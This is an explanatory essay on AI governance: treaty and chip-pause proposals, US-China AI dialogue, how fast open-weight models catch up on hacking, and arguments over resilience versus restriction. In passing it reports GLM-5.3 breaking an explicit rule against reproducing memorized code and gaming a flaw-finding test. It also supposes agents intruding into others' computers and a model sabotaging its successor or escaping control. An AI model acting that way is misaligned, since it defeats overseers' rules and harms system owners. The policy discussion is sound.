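The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but let people keep using today's AI. Inspectors would track chips and check what they were being used for.

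Negotiators have usually limited only what they could check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express uses this example to criticise Amodei, who had proposed the American-Soviet SALT agreements as a model for limiting the speed of AI self-improvement. SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. A treaty could therefore limit chips much more easily than the rate of progress.

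In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed using chip design to limit frontier AI development. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. This "hardwired pause" might last ten years, two of the researchers told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Other members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that large-scale cheating would be hard. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced chipmaking machines. A cheat would also need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond today's best.

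A state that wanted to cheat would need fewer chips as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after five years and only five after ten. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but even if efficiency rose by only 50% a year, 5,200 chips would be enough after ten years, and a state could hide those far more easily than 300,000. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent these efficiency gains, but inspectors would find it very hard to check what researchers are working on.

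A state that could cheat without being caught would comply only if it feared the consequences of cheating. Suppose secretly breaking a treaty raises a state's chance of winning the race by 50 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 8 points. If its leaders think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, cheating looks worthwhile, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the expected loss of 0.08 × 5 = 0.4. If they think it would be ten times as bad, the expected loss is 0.8 and they should keep the treaty. The New Indian Express describes an academic model of the race with a similar result, in which greater fear of a catastrophe, but not a smaller supply of chips, makes the trailing country stop trying to overtake. Sharing credible evidence of danger between governments could therefore greatly improve compliance.

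States can deter one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

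The threat of sabotage works only if a state can tell when its rival is getting close. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was unsure how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less, so it might attack a harmless project or wait too long. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could also start a war. The possibility of sabotage may be more useful as a reason for both sides to accept inspections.

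The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* combines several of these ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan depends on a joint US-China system of regulation. Each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project included this threat because a long slowdown could leave both countries with huge numbers of chips not being used for research. If the agreement then collapsed, they could switch all those chips to research at once, and progress might be faster than if they had never slowed down. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, given how much it requires of political leaders.

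### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to far less than any of these treaties would require. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, neither of which limits what companies may build. The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments expected another exchange by the end of November.

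Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI and were setting up the channel for it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The channel needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover an intrusion like the one in Australia, but Chan's might not.

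Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. But even a modest channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington quickly explained what had happened. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. Congress has not passed such a law, and California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too long for this purpose.

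## Who is responsible once a capability is widely available

Slowing development or restricting a release can delay wide access to a capability, but one that only a single developer has in spring may be available to anyone by winter. The first developer can then no longer prevent misuse by refusing requests or closing accounts, because a criminal can use another company's model or run a private copy. Much of the responsibility for preventing harm then shifts to people and organizations that don't train models, such as hospital IT staff and companies that sell synthetic DNA.

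### How a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly. Rules for frontier models therefore have to cover only the few companies with enormous data centres, but rules for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

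Competitors can copy a model's abilities by distillation without access to its weights, and thieves can steal the weights. Published research spreads the methods. ARI argues that no single developer, however responsible, can control all these routes. Using more computing power when a model runs can also make up for weaker training. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a small open-weight model from Alibaba perform about as well as a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.

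An open-weight release makes a capability available to everyone at once, without dependable safeguards. In August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released the model GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals and that it could still do most of its normal tasks.

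### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured general ability with the index that METR adapted for its study of Anthropic. For each day, Epoch AI looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight one. When it instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

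The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On the institute's simulated network attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time, so its lag on that test was more than seven months.

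Other estimates of the lag are also longer. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing office, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on its index of cyber ability.

| Estimate (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
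| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap may be wider, because open-weight models tend to do relatively better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One reason could be that models memorized relevant material in training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that when the security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on code memorized in training in roughly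 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot a planted flaw without being equally good at finding new ones.

AISI also warned that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence is worrying. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned flaws in Google's Chrome browser into complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On this one test, it took about four months for an open-weight model to match a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but Zhipu's own warnings about the model are consistent with Anthropic's results.

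### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Suppose defenders need nine months to repair the systems that a new hacking ability endangers. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after four months, some systems will remain exposed for another five months. If it arrives after seven months, they will remain exposed for another two.

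Extra preparation time helps more than it seems to, because it reduces both the number of systems exposed and how long they stay exposed. If defenders need nine months to repair 9,000 systems, at 1,000 a month, 5,000 are still vulnerable after four months and 2,000 after seven. The remaining exposure is 12,500 system-months in the first case (5,000 × 5 ÷ 2) and 2,000 in the second (2,000 × 2 ÷ 2), so three more months of preparation would reduce it by 84%. Defenders could reduce the harm further by repairing the systems in hospitals and power grids first.

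Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability for a limited time. Zhipu did this when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the example, a two-week delay, from four months to four and a half, would cut the exposure by 19%.

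Forecasting a capability sooner also lets defenders start earlier. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach its High threshold for hacking and said it was preparing a programme to give trusted defenders access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI first treated a model as High two months later, so defenders who acted on the warning would have had two extra months to prepare.

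### What defenders have to do

The three American state laws on frontier AI do not cover companies that only use or host someone else's model. Most of the duties below are therefore good practice or proposals, unless another law, such as one on medical records, requires them.

Maintainers have to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to the AI model Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credited both more capable models and its better methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms. A maintainer with access to the same model but no staff to check its findings would probably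 gain much less.

Open-source projects often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Few people used to have the skill to do this quickly. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could do something similar with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 per attack. Maintainers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

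The businesses that use the software have to install those fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This is plausible for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital may have to test an update on its medical equipment or wait for the manufacturer to approve it. Businesses also need plans for restoring their systems after a successful attack. Those that run AI agents should test whether the agents obey restrictions before giving them more access. Irregular recommended this after GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule against reproducing remembered code.

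Cloud providers can still enforce some safeguards after a model's weights are public. A provider that offers an open-weight model can screen customers' requests and close suspicious accounts, which nobody can do with a copy on a private computer. But it would struggle to identify an attacker from the bill, since AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less, so an attacker who can wait may not need a cloud provider at all.

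The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes the same point about biology, where people running models on their own hardware can seek help with a weapon without anyone noticing. But an attacker still has to get the materials. A DNA-synthesis company can check whether an order matches part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Every supplier needs to do this, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

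Public health agencies prepare for attacks that other safeguards fail to stop. Toner's examples include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for unusual outbreaks, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert and does not present these as recommendations. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so a government that doubts the danger from AI still has a reason to pay for them.

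### What the first developer still owes

The developer that first creates a capability knows about the danger before anyone else, so only it can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But early access protects only the organisations that get it and can use it. A developer that reports many flaws at once can even make a small project's work harder. Zhipu published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects along with GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is an average of about nine per project, and volunteers maintain many such projects. A developer that reports this many flaws should also provide tested fixes or pay someone to write them.

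A developer that publishes a model's weights has a stronger duty to check the model first, because it can't withdraw it afterwards. But open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both claims can be true, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly don't yet cover open-weight models, even though these are the hardest to withdraw.

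### AI as normal technology

Some critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments should make defence their main strategy rather than restricting models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but mostly only as fast as people and organisations adapt. To benefit from a new model, a company has to build products, reorganise its work and deal with regulations.

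Criminals don't have to wait for any of this, so Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse separately. They argue that the harm depends on who uses a capability, for what, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. They therefore favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over trying to keep models from people who would misuse them.

Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the four kinds of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. Governments would protect democratic institutions and civil society, build the technical and policy skills that defence requires, take steps that help however AI develops, and adopt some measures that make sense only if people keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat gathering better evidence as a major goal in itself.

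In 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* restated the argument that nuclear controls could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Open-weight models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a government that seriously tried to keep an ability from spreading would need ever stricter controls. It might start by licensing releases, then ban open weights, and later restrict what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be greater in a society that had neglected its defences.

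Kapoor and Narayanan point to computer security as a precedent. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Governments didn't ban them, and defenders turned them into everyday tools. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could shut down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now, and call Anthropic's early-access programme important but insufficient.

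They argue that governments have done so little because resilience needs many institutions to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must share information, and thousands of organisations must improve their systems. Restricting a few AI companies is much simpler, and it puts the burden on those that created the danger.

The argument is strong for hacking, where people can repair the flaws and competitors catch up within months. It is less convincing about who should pay. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but the costs then fall on hospitals and taxpayers, who didn't create the danger. They may also underestimate how much a few months matter, since three months changed the exposure sixfold in the example of 9,000 systems. They accept that restricting access can help in the short run, so they are closer to Toner than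 their criticism of nonproliferation suggests.

### Harms that leave little time to adapt

The 2026 essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agreed with them about jobs but thought dangerous abilities could emerge that even developers didn't expect, and that this justified stronger government action. Mythos gives his view some support. ARI reports that Mythos's hacking skill did not come from specialised training, and defenders can't use a buffer to prepare for an ability until someone knows it exists.

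In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic, oliviahelens, also concedes that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right about work in 2035. She thinks the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Answering that much broader question wouldn't show a government how to divide its effort between defences and limits on models.

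An engineered pandemic would test resilience more directly. Suppose ten people are infected, the number of infections doubles every five days, and a vaccine takes 100 days. The number would double 20 times, to about 10 million. If masks and early detection slowed the doubling time to ten days, it would reach only about 10,000. Masks and monitoring could therefore reduce infections a thousandfold, but only if they were already in place.

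Building defences may take much longer than the time before open-weight models gain the same capability. If a country needs three years to prepare and those models arrive after six months, it is exposed for two and a half years. Delaying the models by a year would still leave it exposed for a year and a half. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can already make these harder to get. The trial in which AI gave beginners no measurable help in the laboratory is consistent with this, although it did not test experts. When a single failure could kill millions, a government has good reason to delay the spread of the capability while it builds defences.

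Resilience helps least with loss of control. The buffer protects people from the later spread of an ability, but a model that escapes its developer's control can do harm as soon as the first developer builds it. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger, because people have long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

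Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to requiring developers to monitor their own agents, which would be useful either way. Fixing software flaws would also make it harder for runaway agents to break into other companies. But it would not stop a model from sabotaging its successor inside the company that built both. Only that company, or someone with the power to inspect it, could prevent that.
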